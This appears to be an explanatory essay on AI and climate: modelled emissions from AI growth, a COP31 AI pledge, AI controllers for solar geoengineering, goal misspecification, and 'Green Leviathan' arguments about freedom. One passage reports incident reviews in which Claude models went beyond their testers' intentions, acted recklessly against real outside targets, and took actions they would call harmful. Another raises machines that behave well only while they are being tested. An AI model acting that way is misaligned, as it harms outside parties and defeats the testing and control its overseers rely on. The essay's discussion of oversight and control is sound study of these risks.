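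Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in 2024 that AI could add 10 to 30 billion barrels to US oil reserves by helping companies extract more from shale. Burning all of that would release 4–13 billion tonnes of CO2, equal to three to nine years of the savings the IEA hopes for. The analysts also thought AI could lower the oil price needed to make new drilling worthwhile by about $5 a barrel. Suppose that cuts the price of oil from $80 to $75, and that people use 3% more oil in the long run for every 10% fall in price. The world's oil emissions of about 12 billion tonnes a year would then rise by about 0.2 billion, slightly more than all data centres emit today.

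These estimates are rough, and AI also helps oil companies find methane leaks. But no company counts the extra oil in its data centre accounts, and an audit of AI's electricity use would not include it either.

### Putting AI into a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang added AI to DICE, the best-known of the integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, emissions, warming and climate damage in one set of equations. The economist William Nordhaus created DICE and later won a Nobel prize for this work. Tol is unlikely to overstate the dangers of climate change. In 2014 he took his name off a summary by the UN's climate panel because he thought it exaggerated them.

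In DICE, an imaginary planner decides every five years how much of the world's output to consume, how much to invest and how much to spend on cutting emissions. Ye and colleagues gave the planner another choice, which is how much to invest in AI. In their version AI raises growth by speeding up innovation and by letting machines do more of the work. Innovation gets harder as the economy advances:

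productivity growth = baseline growth + θ × extra AI output ÷ (productivity)^β

Here θ sets how strongly AI helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Emissions depend on how much equipment the world owns, with AI equipment counted separately because it uses more energy:

emissions = (1 − share saved by AI) × (c₁ × ordinary capital + c₂ × AI capital)

c₁ and c₂ are the emissions per dollar of each kind of capital. The researchers started c₂ at 0.23 kilograms, nearly twice c₁, and both fall over time. The share saved by AI rises towards a ceiling of 10%. They chose this so that AI saves 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the estimates by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues. Any further cuts cost money, and the planner makes them only if policy calls for them.

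AI also helps people adapt, through better flood warnings for example. Damage is a share of the world's output, T is the warming in °C, and K is AI capital:

damage = 0.003467 × T² × (0.58 + 0.42 × (K in 2020 ÷ K)^0.1736)

Without AI's help, 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of output. AI capital grows from $0.95 trillion in 2020 to $51.5 trillion in 2050, which lowers the cost to about 2.5%. With unlimited AI, the cost would be 1.8%.

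The researchers ran the model for two scenarios. In the first, AI matters about as much as computers and the internet have, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. In the second, AI sets off a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%. Both scenarios assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100.

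| Weak climate policy | No AI | AI like computers | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Economic gain from AI | – | 7.1% | 85.9% |
| Climate loss caused by AI | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |

(The gains and losses are permanent changes in what people can consume.)

The figures for 2100 show how the channels combine. In the computer-like case, faster growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes and the AI sector itself 9.9 billion. In the industrial revolution they add 21.2 and 40.4 billion. AI's useful applications then take roughly 10% off everything:

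computer-like: (61.8 + 12.8 + 9.9) × 0.9 ≈ 76

industrial revolution: (61.8 + 21.2 + 40.4) × 0.9 ≈ 111

AI's applications therefore save more than 8 billion tonnes a year in either case, but total emissions still rise. Adding up the savings from individual projects, as the AI companies do, would not show this increase.

The extra warming in the computer-like case is only 0.1°C partly because the estimate stops in 2100 and the extra emissions come late. If policy stayed weak permanently, the Earth would eventually warm by 6.4°C, compared with 5.4°C without AI. This longer-term scenario assumes centuries of weak policy, so it should not be read as a forecast.

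Ye and colleagues also estimated that, for AI to add nothing overall, its applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy (its emissions per unit of output) by about 28% in the computer-like case and 90% in the industrial revolution case. By 2050, the first cut would take the world from Cambodia's present carbon intensity to Greece's, and the second from Pakistan's to Sweden's. The highest estimate of savings by Stern and colleagues, 5.4 billion tonnes, is only about 9% of today's emissions. The 90% figure looks high, because halving total emissions would be enough to cancel AI's effect in 2100 itself. Perhaps the earlier decades, when the AI sector is growing fastest, are harder to offset.

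### What a carbon price would change

In the model, a carbon price removes most of the economic loss from the warming AI causes. At the price that maximises welfare, this loss falls from 1.6% to 0.3% in the computer-like case and from 23.2% to 1.0% in the industrial revolution case. That price would be $105 a tonne in both cases in 2050, rising by 2100 to $291 in the first case and $557 in the second.

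Even with the optimal carbon price, AI adds to warming. The world warms by 2.6°C this century without AI, 2.8°C if AI is like computers and 3.3°C if it is like an industrial revolution. The planner accepts the extra heat because people are much richer and AI helps them cope with it. Someone who cares about coral reefs, or about countries that share little of the new wealth, may disagree. DICE treats the world as one average household, so it cannot represent that disagreement.

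Limiting warming to 2°C is also affordable in the model. The loss, including the cost of cutting emissions, is then 0.8% or 2.6%, which is small compared with the gains from AI. Climate policy makes AI a better investment by preventing damage that would lower its returns. An AI company that trusts its growth forecasts therefore has reason to want a high carbon price.

### What the result depends on

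DICE's baseline without AI is pessimistic. It has emissions rising to 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, while actual CO2 emissions are about 43 billion and barely growing. Its 3.4°C of warming is also well above UNEP's projection of 2.8°C. If every figure were scaled down in proportion, so that emissions without AI stayed at 43.3 billion, AI would add less than in the original results, but still about 10 billion tonnes a year in the computer-like case and 35 billion in the industrial revolution case.

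The model's treatment of clean technology matters more. It assumes that emissions per dollar of capital fall along a path fixed in advance, which AI's inventions can speed up only through the savings capped at 10%. It also assumes that AI doesn't make other emission cuts cheaper. In the industrial revolution scenario, AI therefore more than doubles the growth rate by speeding up research, but this research hardly helps anyone build better solar panels or batteries, which is very hard to believe.

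The largest single item, the AI sector in the industrial revolution scenario, shows the problem. By 2100 it adds 40.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year, about a hundred times what the UN expects from data centres in 2030. If all of these emissions came from electricity as dirty as in the UN's forecast, the AI sector would use about three times as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Some of the emissions come from construction, but companies buying power on that scale for decades would still have a strong incentive to find something cheaper than gas, and solar power often is already.

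Ye and colleagues also tested other ceilings, from zero to 20%. At 20%, by the same arithmetic as before, emissions in 2100 would be about 68 billion tonnes in the computer-like case and 99 billion in the industrial-revolution case, still above the 61.8 billion without AI. So the result holds across that range, but it depends on the assumption that AI's help with clean energy stays modest. The companies claim that this help will be large, and the model cannot show that they are wrong.

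Discounting, which means counting future losses for less than present ones, affects how much the warming matters. Economists usually set the rate like this:

discount rate = impatience + η × growth

Impatience is how much less people care about later years simply because they are later, and η is how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Ye and colleagues used 1.1% and 1.35, the average recommendations in a survey of economists. With growth of 2.1%, the discount rate is 3.9%, and $100 of damage in 2100 counts for about $6 today. With growth of 4.1%, the rate is 6.6%, and the same damage counts for less than $1. This helps to explain why the optimal carbon price in 2025 is lower in the industrial revolution case ($36) than in the computer-like case ($53), even though warming is worse in the industrial revolution case.

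Nicholas Stern's approach to discounting gives later generations nearly as much weight as the present one. With his values, climate losses under weak policy cancel 45% of AI's gains in the industrial revolution scenario, rather than 27%. With Nordhaus's earlier values, they cancel 18%.

Assumptions about climate damage, on which economists disagree, make an even bigger difference. In the computer-like case, the climate loss under weak policy cancels 5% of AI's gains with the mildest damage estimate the researchers tried, and 106% with the harshest. In the harshest case, AI would leave people slightly worse off than if nobody had developed it.

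### Would a superintelligence fit in the model?

Growth of 4.1% a year is fast but far slower than some people expect from machines that could do all human work. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought such machines could plausibly push growth above 30% a year this century. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years, compared with 17 years at 4.1%. Labour also keeps at least 60% of income in the model's industrial revolution, which would make little sense if robots could do every job. So a superintelligence would fall outside the range that Ye and colleagues studied.

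It would be outside on the helpful side as well, if it could invent far better clean energy. Which effect wins depends on whether emissions per unit of output fall as fast as output grows. Emissions stay level when:

yearly fall in carbon intensity = growth ÷ (1 + growth)

Growth of 4.1% a year requires a fall of 3.9% a year, and growth of 30% requires a fall of 23%. The world achieved a fall of about 1.8% a year between 2015 and 2021.

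A fall of 23% a year sounds impossible, but very fast growth makes it easier in one respect. After five years of 30% growth, nearly three-quarters of the economy would be new. If all the new power plants and factories were clean, emissions would not rise at all, however fast the economy grew, and they would fall as the old plants closed. If the new plants burned gas, emissions would almost quadruple in the same five years. (Waste heat would become a problem later in either case.)

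Whether AI causes more warming than it prevents therefore depends on what people, or machines, choose to build first. So far AI companies have mostly connected their data centres to existing grids, and in the Harvard study fossil fuels supplied more than half of the power data centres used. A superintelligence could change this by making clean power quicker to build than gas plants. Making it cheaper might not be enough, because competing companies will pay a lot to get power a year earlier.

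### What signatories promised in Antalya

Türkiye, which hosted COP31 in Antalya, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a pledge on AI on 16 November. Signatories promise to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, design and buy AI responsibly, support measurement of its environmental effects, and strengthen funding and computing for climate uses of AI, especially in poor countries (ITU, 2026).

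Signatories can decide how much of this to do. The COP31 text calls the aims voluntary and affirms that they "create no new obligations". Each part gives examples of suitable action, such as "increasing the share" of data centres that run on low-emission power, but sets no target or date. An annex lists further optional commitments, including to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on low-emission power and to ask AI providers to disclose their energy use. Signatories will review progress together at each climate summit until 2030.

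Türkiye's industry minister counted 80 declarations of support and 271 specific commitments on the day the Antalya AI Pledge was launched, according to Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt*. The companies that matter most, the US tech giants, were largely missing, according to the headline of *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). When the text came out in October, World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) called for more accountability. Some campaigners want an immediate moratorium on large data centres, and Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many European countries to demand one.

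At the launch, Simon Stiell told the companies that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". Disclosure would make such claims easier to check, and researchers would no longer have to look for data centres in satellite images. But the pledge deals mainly with computing and helpful applications. Its four parts omit emissions from faster growth and AI that finds oil. A carbon price would address both, because it applies to a tonne of CO2 whether or not AI contributed to it.

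## Could a machine be trusted to control the climate?

A short computer program can already hold the average temperature of a simulated Earth close to a target, using arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet. It is much harder to write down a target that covers everything people care about, or to find out whether a strategy that worked in a simulation will work on the real Earth.

### The climate as a control loop

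A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the boiler up or down. Engineers call this a control loop. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes solar geoengineering as a control loop in which satellites measure the temperature and how much sunlight the particles block.

| Part of the loop | Heated room | Solar geoengineering |
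|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Thermometer | Weather stations, ocean buoys, satellites |
| Model | More heating makes the room warmer | Estimate of how much each tonne of particles cools the Earth |
| Goal | 20°C | For example, 1.5°C above pre-industrial times |
| Action | Turn the boiler up or down | Spray more or less |
| Correction | Measure again in a few minutes | Measure again in a year |

A control loop can work even when its model is somewhat wrong. If each tonne of particles cools the Earth less than expected, the next measured temperature will be too high and the controller will add more particles.

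Most of this research concerns solar geoengineering because spraying is the only response to climate change that people could adjust from year to year. A machine could also recommend a carbon tax, but a government would have to pass it, and the effect on temperature would take decades to show.

### How a controller holds a temperature

Most studies use sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective droplets in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In the simulations behind *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024), a controller sets how much to inject at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south. At the end of each simulated year, it adjusts the amounts for the next year to keep three temperature measures on target: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.

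For the global average, the calculation looks like this:

next year's injection = forecast + 6 × this year's error + 4 × sum of all errors so far

The injection is in millions of tonnes and the errors are in °C. (The 6 and the 4 are round numbers for illustration. Designers tune them for each climate model.) Suppose the target is 1.5°C and the model forecasts that next year will need 8 million tonnes. This year came out at 1.60°C, an error of 0.10°C, and earlier errors add up to 0.05°C:

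next year's injection = 8 + 6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.15 = 9.2 million tonnes

The controller then divides the 9.2 million tonnes among the four latitudes, sending more north if the northern hemisphere is too warm compared with the southern.

The sum of past errors corrects for a forecast that is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose the forecast is always a million tonnes too low, and each million tonnes cools the Earth by 0.1°C. Without the sum, the temperature would settle about 0.06°C above the target, because the controller sprays extra only while there is an error. With the sum, the extra spraying grows until the error is gone.

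This works well in simulations. The first simulations to use several injection sites in this way, recorded in UCAR's *SO2 injection control and feedback simulations*, aimed to hold all three numbers at their 2020 levels until 2099 while emissions rose very steeply. *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system* (Richter, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) used the method to hold warming at 1.5°C from 2035.

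However, the controller also reacts to natural swings. *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control* examines this problem. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can raise a year's global temperature by about 0.15°C. The formula above would then add 1.5 million tonnes of spraying, even though the warmth would have faded by itself.

Rainfall is a bigger weakness. *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers of this type keep temperatures reasonably steady, even within regions, but not rainfall. Nobody had by then used one to control more than three quantities at once, and setting one up takes a lot of manual work.

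### Letting an algorithm find the strategy

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to higher scores. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, were the first to propose using this method for solar geoengineering. Their controller would choose one of 10 levels of aerosol spraying for each of 73 bands of latitude, which makes 10⁷³ possible choices a year. They suggested scoring the controller by the worst change in temperature and rainfall anywhere on Earth, so that good results in most places could not make up for a disaster in one.

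They did not train such a controller. Their climate model took about 15 hours to simulate a year, so they planned to train an emulator, a neural network that would imitate the model in milliseconds.

Quan and colleagues did train one, with an older and simpler climate model. They doubled the CO2 in the simulated air all at once and let the algorithm adjust the particles in seven bands of latitude every month for 30 years. Then they reset the model and ran it again. The score combined changes in temperature with changes in rainfall minus evaporation, and a perfect score was zero. The algorithm began with random choices and scored −400. After 34 attempts it reached −99, compared with −124 for the best layer of particles that didn't vary by place or time.

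The algorithm also found a strategy that the researchers had not programmed in. When spraying began only after the Earth had warmed by a further 1.5°C, it started with about 50% more particles than it needed in the long run and cut back over the next ten years. This makes sense because the oceans hold a lot of heat, and a heavy dose cools them faster. Quan and colleagues point out that it would also mean using the most particles when people had the least experience with them.

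The score counted the climate's natural year-to-year variation as a deviation from the target. The researchers scored five-year averages to discourage the algorithm from smoothing out this variation, but it still did so slightly when its task was to prevent warming from the start.

The experiment showed that the method can work, but it left out much of the difficulty. The particles did not drift or clump together, the simulated ocean had no currents, and the algorithm set the amount of particles in each band directly, without having to fly them there. Quan and colleagues also did not test the algorithm against the standard controllers.

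### An algorithm that chooses policies

Reinforcement learning can also search for climate policies. An early paper, *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019), used two very simple models that combine the climate and the economy. The smaller one tracks carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. At each step the algorithm could promote clean energy through taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. It had to keep carbon below a ceiling and world output above $40 trillion a year.

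The algorithm found paths that stayed within both limits, although an earlier method had found none. These paths began with both policies and later dropped the one limiting growth. Whether a path succeeded depended on when it dropped that policy.

The algorithm showed two weaknesses in the larger model, which has seven quantities. For much of its training it did nothing between years 20 and 60, which looked harmless until carbon passed the ceiling after year 100. It took many more attempts to learn to act early. Its performance also fell sharply when the researchers added random errors to its measurements, which is a problem because real measurements always contain errors.

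The most useful result for judging a machine manager is that, in the smaller model, two reasonable ways of scoring "stay within safe limits" led to very different futures. When the algorithm earned a point for every step within the limits, some runs ended just inside them, with an economy that had no renewable energy. The algorithm then had to manage the economy forever to stay within the limits, and it could no longer reach the region where management could safely stop. When the score measured the distance from the limits, every fully trained run ended with abundant clean energy.

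### Meeting the target by the wrong means

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses climate examples to explain this problem. In one, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It invents a catalyst that quickly restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate.

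In interviews he has described a machine that is supposed to return CO2 to its pre-industrial level. The easiest way to do this is to get rid of the people who emit it. If its designers forbid killing, the machine can use social media to persuade people over decades to have fewer children, until nobody is left. Each new rule blocks one method but leaves the machine free to look for another.

Such failures begin when someone turns a goal into a formula. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) notes that people usually state the aims of geoengineering in words, whereas control theory requires a quantity to maximise or minimise. Anything left out of that quantity has no effect on the machine's score, so the machine will sacrifice any amount of it for a slight improvement.

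A small example shows how this could happen without an exotic catalyst. A machine has 10 million tonnes of particles to divide between the tropics and the rest of the world, and must remove 1.2°C of warming. Particles over the tropics cool the Earth more because they meet more sunlight:

cooling = 0.12 × tropical particles + 0.08 × particles elsewhere

They also weaken the monsoon. In this example, the warming has raised monsoon rain by 6%, and the particles change it as follows:

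change in monsoon rain (%) = 6 − 2.5 × tropical particles − 0.2 × particles elsewhere

The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of three plans:

| Tropics (million tonnes) | Elsewhere (million tonnes) | Warming left | Monsoon rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.00°C | −19.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20°C | −7.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.28°C | −2.9% |

If the machine's only goal is to minimise the error in global temperature, it picks the first plan, which is perfect by that measure and would ruin harvests. Its designers could add rainfall to the score:

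penalty = (warming left ÷ 0.5)² + (change in rain ÷ 10)²

The penalties are then 3.61, 0.72 and 0.40, so the machine picks the third plan. But that choice depends on treating a 10% change in rain as being as bad as half a degree of warming. If the designers divide by 50 instead of 10, the machine picks the first plan again. No climate measurement can determine which number is right, so somebody has to choose it.

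A real optimiser made much the same mistake in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026). The researchers warmed the oceans in an atmospheric model by 4°C and used an algorithm to set how strongly to cool each of five bands of ocean. The algorithm could calculate how a small change in each band would affect the result, and it updated these settings every eight simulated days.

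When its goal was the average temperature over land, it removed 93.2% of the warming. But it concentrated the cooling on the equator, which turned the extra tropical rain of the warmer world into a shortage of about the same size. When the goal was to restore the pattern of temperature from place to place, it removed 92.3% of the warming, and the error in equatorial rain was almost ten times smaller. Anyone who looked only at average temperature would have preferred the first strategy, since it removed slightly more of the warming and needed less cooling.

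The second strategy is encouraging because rainfall recovered even though it was not part of the goal. The same may not happen with real aerosol particles. Dubey and colleagues cite earlier simulations of aerosol injection in which pursuing temperature goals did not restore rainfall, so researchers had to add rainfall to the goals. Their own algorithm cooled the sea surface directly, which nobody can do, and they call the work an idealised demonstration. They advise checking quantities that the optimiser was not set to improve, and this advice would apply to any machine that proposes a climate strategy.

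### Would a cleverer machine know better?

A machine able to invent Russell's catalyst would surely know that people need oxygen, and today's chatbots would probably reject the plan if asked about it. This is a good reply to the idea that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions, but it does not show that the machine would act on what it understood.

Recent evidence suggests that an AI model's judgment of what is harmful does not always guide its actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examined cases in which Claude models went beyond what their testers intended and acted against real outside targets. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued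 their tasks recklessly. The institute found that a model would often say an action was harmful when asked about it separately, yet still take it during the task.

None of these tests involved the climate, and the institute had turned some safeguards off. Newer models also behaved better. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how a future climate controller would act, but they show that a capable model can pursue a task in ways its makers would reject. The confusion about what was real is particularly relevant because a climate controller would have learned almost entirely in simulations.

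### Only one Earth to practise on

The algorithm that Quan and colleagues trained needed 1,020 simulated years of practice. It used 34 attempts of 30 years each and started each one with a fresh planet, but it would get only one attempt on the real Earth. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, contrasts problems like this with steering wind-farm turbines, where the goal is clear and operators can measure success directly. With the climate, people dispute the goals, each intervention changes the system, and there is no safe way to learn by trial and error.

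The oceans also delay the results. If only the top 70 metres or so of the sea had to cool, the share of the final temperature change that appears after t years would be roughly:

share = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 5)

Excluding the deep ocean, which takes centuries to respond, 18% of the cooling would appear after one year and 63% after five. A controller that didn't wait long enough might detect too little cooling and keep adding particles, as someone waiting for a shower to warm up turns the tap too far.

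Natural variation then makes the results hard to read. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) uses simulations in which the target falls from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C over ten years. That is 0.05°C a year, about half of an ordinary swing between one year and the next. Rainfall is much worse. Suppose a region's yearly rain typically varies by 15% and the particles reduce it by 5%. To be fairly confident that the change is real, researchers need enough years for twice the uncertainty in the average to shrink to 5%:

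years = (2 × 15 ÷ 5)² = 36

Farmers could suffer a weaker monsoon for a generation before anybody could show that the machine had caused it. People could also blame the machine for a drought that would have happened anyway.

In *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), scientists at Stardust Labs, a company developing particles for solar geoengineering, say that laboratory and small outdoor experiments can test whether the particles are toxic or damage the ozone layer. But they admit that no experiment too small to affect the climate can measure what full deployment would do to it. This admission is more credible because the company has an interest in making the technology look manageable.

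Some mistakes would also be permanent, such as drying out a rainforest until its species died.

An alternative is to practise on emulators, which can simulate thousands of years with little computing power. They have improved a lot. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on weather records from 1979 to 2014. Most reproduced the average climate of the recent past more closely than the conventional model in the comparison. The organisers excluded CO2 as an input because a model can infer the date from the gas's steady rise and memorise when each El Niño happened.

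The models' predictions differed much more when Henn and colleagues warmed the oceans by 2°C and 4°C, beyond anything in the training data. Three of the eight models predicted that the land would cool, which is implausible, while some of the others came close to the conventional model. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found that NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with the equations of physics, behaved most like conventional models. Another AI model tracked the warming during its training years, but its simulated climate then drifted back towards its usual state.

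This is a serious problem for a controller, which would deliberately create conditions that no record contains. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats whether AI climate models respond reliably to unseen conditions as the central question for the field. Researchers have started to use simulated data to cover such conditions. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a dataset of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first of its kind for machine learning to include aerosol injection. An emulator trained on it could learn how those models respond to the particles, but it would also learn the models' errors.

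An optimiser makes errors in a climate model more dangerous, because it searches for strategies that score well, and an error can make a bad strategy score well. Testing a strategy in other models helps, although agreement between them is reassuring only if they do not share the same error. Dubey and colleagues ran their strategy unchanged in two AI models, and in both it restored temperature and rainfall patterns better than uniform cooling did. But one model showed only about half of the expected land warming to begin with, and the other became unstable after roughly a year.

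### Limiting what the machine can do

The simplest protection is to use a narrow controller. The standard program chooses four injection rates and has no other way to affect the world, so it can't invent a catalyst or run a social media campaign, which largely answers Russell's more extreme examples. People can also check its arithmetic line by line, whereas Quan and colleagues warn that a strategy stored in a neural network may be hard to understand. But a narrow controller does not protect the monsoon, since the optimiser in Dubey's experiment controlled only five numbers and still dried the equator.

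A more capable machine could advise while people decide. Strnad and colleagues meant their algorithm to be used as a source of ideas about which policies work, and Galaz and colleagues see AI as a way to improve people's decisions. Solar geoengineering suits this arrangement because it is slow. Waxman and colleagues want operators to be able to adjust the particles monthly, since the atmosphere's fastest responses take weeks, and the standard controllers change their plans only once a year. People would have time to question a proposal and run it through independent models. A power grid may need an automatic response because it can fail in seconds, but solar geoengineering is slow enough for people to keep making the decisions.

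Advice can still turn into control if nobody can evaluate it. Officials may approve a recommendation as a formality if it comes from a system that has outperformed them for 20 years. Requiring the system to present several plans, with the effects of each on every region, would protect them better than having it produce one plan with the best score.

People could also give a machine authority in stages. At first it might be free to change the yearly injection by no more than half a million tonnes without permission. If each million tonnes cools the Earth by 0.1°C, one bad decision would shift the eventual temperature by only 0.05°C. Ten bad decisions in a row could add up to half a degree, but people would have had ten chances to intervene. The rule would need exceptions. After a large volcanic eruption, which can put more than 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in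 a day, the machine might need to cut its own spraying quickly. (Stopping altogether brings a separate danger, termination shock.)

People also learn less from a cautious start. If the first stage reduces a region's rain by 2.5% instead of 5%, detecting the change takes 144 years instead of 36. A machine that behaves well with a little authority may not do so with a lot, particularly if it can tell when people are testing it. And if people wait until they urgently need to reverse warming, a slow start will conflict with the heavy early dose that the algorithm in Quan's experiment found best.

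Better alignment would address the goal itself. Russell's proposal is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 95% chance that people would accept a plan's effect on rainfall. The plan is worth 10 points if they would and −100 if they would not, and asking them costs 1 point:

act without asking: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

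ask first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The machine scores higher by asking people first, because they can stop the plan if they object. If it were certain of their wishes, asking would only lower its score by a point, so the safety comes from its uncertainty. Such a machine would be far more useful than a narrow controller, since it could detect harms that its designers forgot to list.

Nobody has yet shown how to build that attitude reliably into a very capable system, though newer models' better behaviour suggests that developers can make progress. Even a machine that always asked would depend on people being able to answer. Farmers can say that they do not want to lose a fifth of the monsoon, but a plan may have to run for many years before they or the machine know that it would cause this.

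## Who would choose the machine's climate goal, and would people stay free?

Even if a machine could reliably hold the Earth at whatever temperature people set, somebody would still have to choose that temperature. If reaching it required people to drive less or eat less beef, somebody would also have to decide how much to pressure them.

### The Green Leviathan

In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, asks whether AI could save the planet only if people lost their political freedom. The book begins with a story that Ritter retells in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (2022). An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find the world green and safe. Then he discovers that the whole world has become a prison, in which smart technology controls everyone's behaviour.

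The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in constant fear of violence, so they should accept an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, who keeps the peace. *AI for climate* (Coeckelbergh, 2020) applies this reasoning to countries, which have no government above them and can leave the work of cutting emissions to others. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. If the country would suffer 2% of that damage, it would spend $50 to save itself $4. It has no selfish reason to act, although the world as a whole would gain $150.

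A Green Leviathan would force every country to cut its emissions. AI would collect the data, work out a policy and regulate countries and individuals. This is a guardian in the sense used earlier. Coeckelbergh also compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it.

Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to show what people might be tempted to accept. His more immediate worry is that some people will use AI to dominate others, the danger he named in an interview reported in *AI development must be guided by global unity and ethics* (2024).

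The comparison with Hobbes has a weakness. Hobbes's subjects give up their liberty to protect their own lives from a danger they already face, whereas much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people in other countries or to people not yet born. Protecting those people may be a good reason to accept limits, but fewer people would agree to absolute rule for that purpose than to save their own lives.

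### Did Lovelock want to suspend democracy?

Lovelock did suggest suspending democracy, though more tentatively than people sometimes imply. He told the Guardian in March 2010, a few months after the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while". In the rest of the passage, which Andrew Dobson quotes in *James Lovelock: greenery vs democracy*, Lovelock compared climate change to a major war, in which a few trusted people have to take charge. He said they should be accountable, and that there was no alternative to democracy. He was also talking about human leaders, nine years before he wrote about cyborgs.

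The war comparison supports his case less than it seems to. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, but Parliament kept sitting, and in May 1940 a debate there brought down the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. Warming from CO2 also lasts for centuries, much longer than a war, so "a while" could be a very long time.

Dobson, a political theorist, traces the idea to the 1970s, when several writers argued that only an authoritarian state could make people live within the planet's limits. William Ophuls, one of the best known, thought liberal democracy depended on abundance and could not survive ecological scarcity. His argument looks less convincing now that solar power and other clean electricity are so cheap, because there is less need for a state to ration energy.

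### Why Coeckelbergh calls it a false dilemma

Coeckelbergh replies to the Green Leviathan that there are options between an authoritarian world government and laissez-faire, in which everyone emits as they please. European countries already restrict some choices for the sake of the climate while leaving their citizens free in most other ways. He admits it is very hard to say how much freedom is enough, particularly at the global level, where political cultures differ more.

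He also thinks the dilemma depends on too narrow an idea of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, which is freedom from interference, from positive freedom, which is being your own master. Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, develops the positive idea using the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who measure freedom by what people are actually able to do and be.

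When the rising sea makes a rice farmer's fields too salty, she can no longer make a living from her land. Her negative freedom is intact, because nobody forbids her to grow rice, but she has lost an important option. If a carbon tax elsewhere helps to prevent such losses, it takes some options away from drivers but preserves more important ones for farmers. A climate rule may therefore increase freedom overall.

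Berlin himself distrusted positive freedom, because rulers can claim to know what people would want if they were wiser and then coerce them in the name of their own liberty. A Green Leviathan could easily make the same claim. Ritter explains that Coeckelbergh guards against this with an idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, that citizens have to work out the common good together by trying things and correcting them. Nussbaum also says people must be able to take part in politics. A guardian that gave people food, safety and a mild climate would still take away their part in politics, so it would fail by the positive standard as well as the negative one.

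This is a good answer to the philosophical argument for a Green Leviathan, but it does not solve the practical problem of free riding. Ritter doubts whether strong, democratic institutions with global reach are politically possible.

### Nudging by AI

AI could also change people's behaviour without giving orders. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, steers people by changing how choices are presented, without removing any options or changing prices much. A canteen might list the vegetarian dish first. AI could go further by choosing the message and timing most likely to influence each person.

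Simple nudges can strongly influence what people choose. In 2015 Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz reported an experiment with about 40,000 German households shopping for electricity online. About 7% chose green power when they had to tick a box to get it, compared with 69% when the box was already ticked.

Both sides can use this result. If one box changes so many decisions, most customers probably had no strong preference for the nudge to override. But it also means that whoever designed the website largely made the decision for them.

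Coeckelbergh objects that nudges bypass people's reasoning. People keep their options, and so their negative freedom, but someone else decides what is good for them and uses their mental habits to steer them toward it. He thinks one could argue that covert manipulation has no place in a liberal democracy, but he concedes that some combination of coercion and nudging seems necessary.

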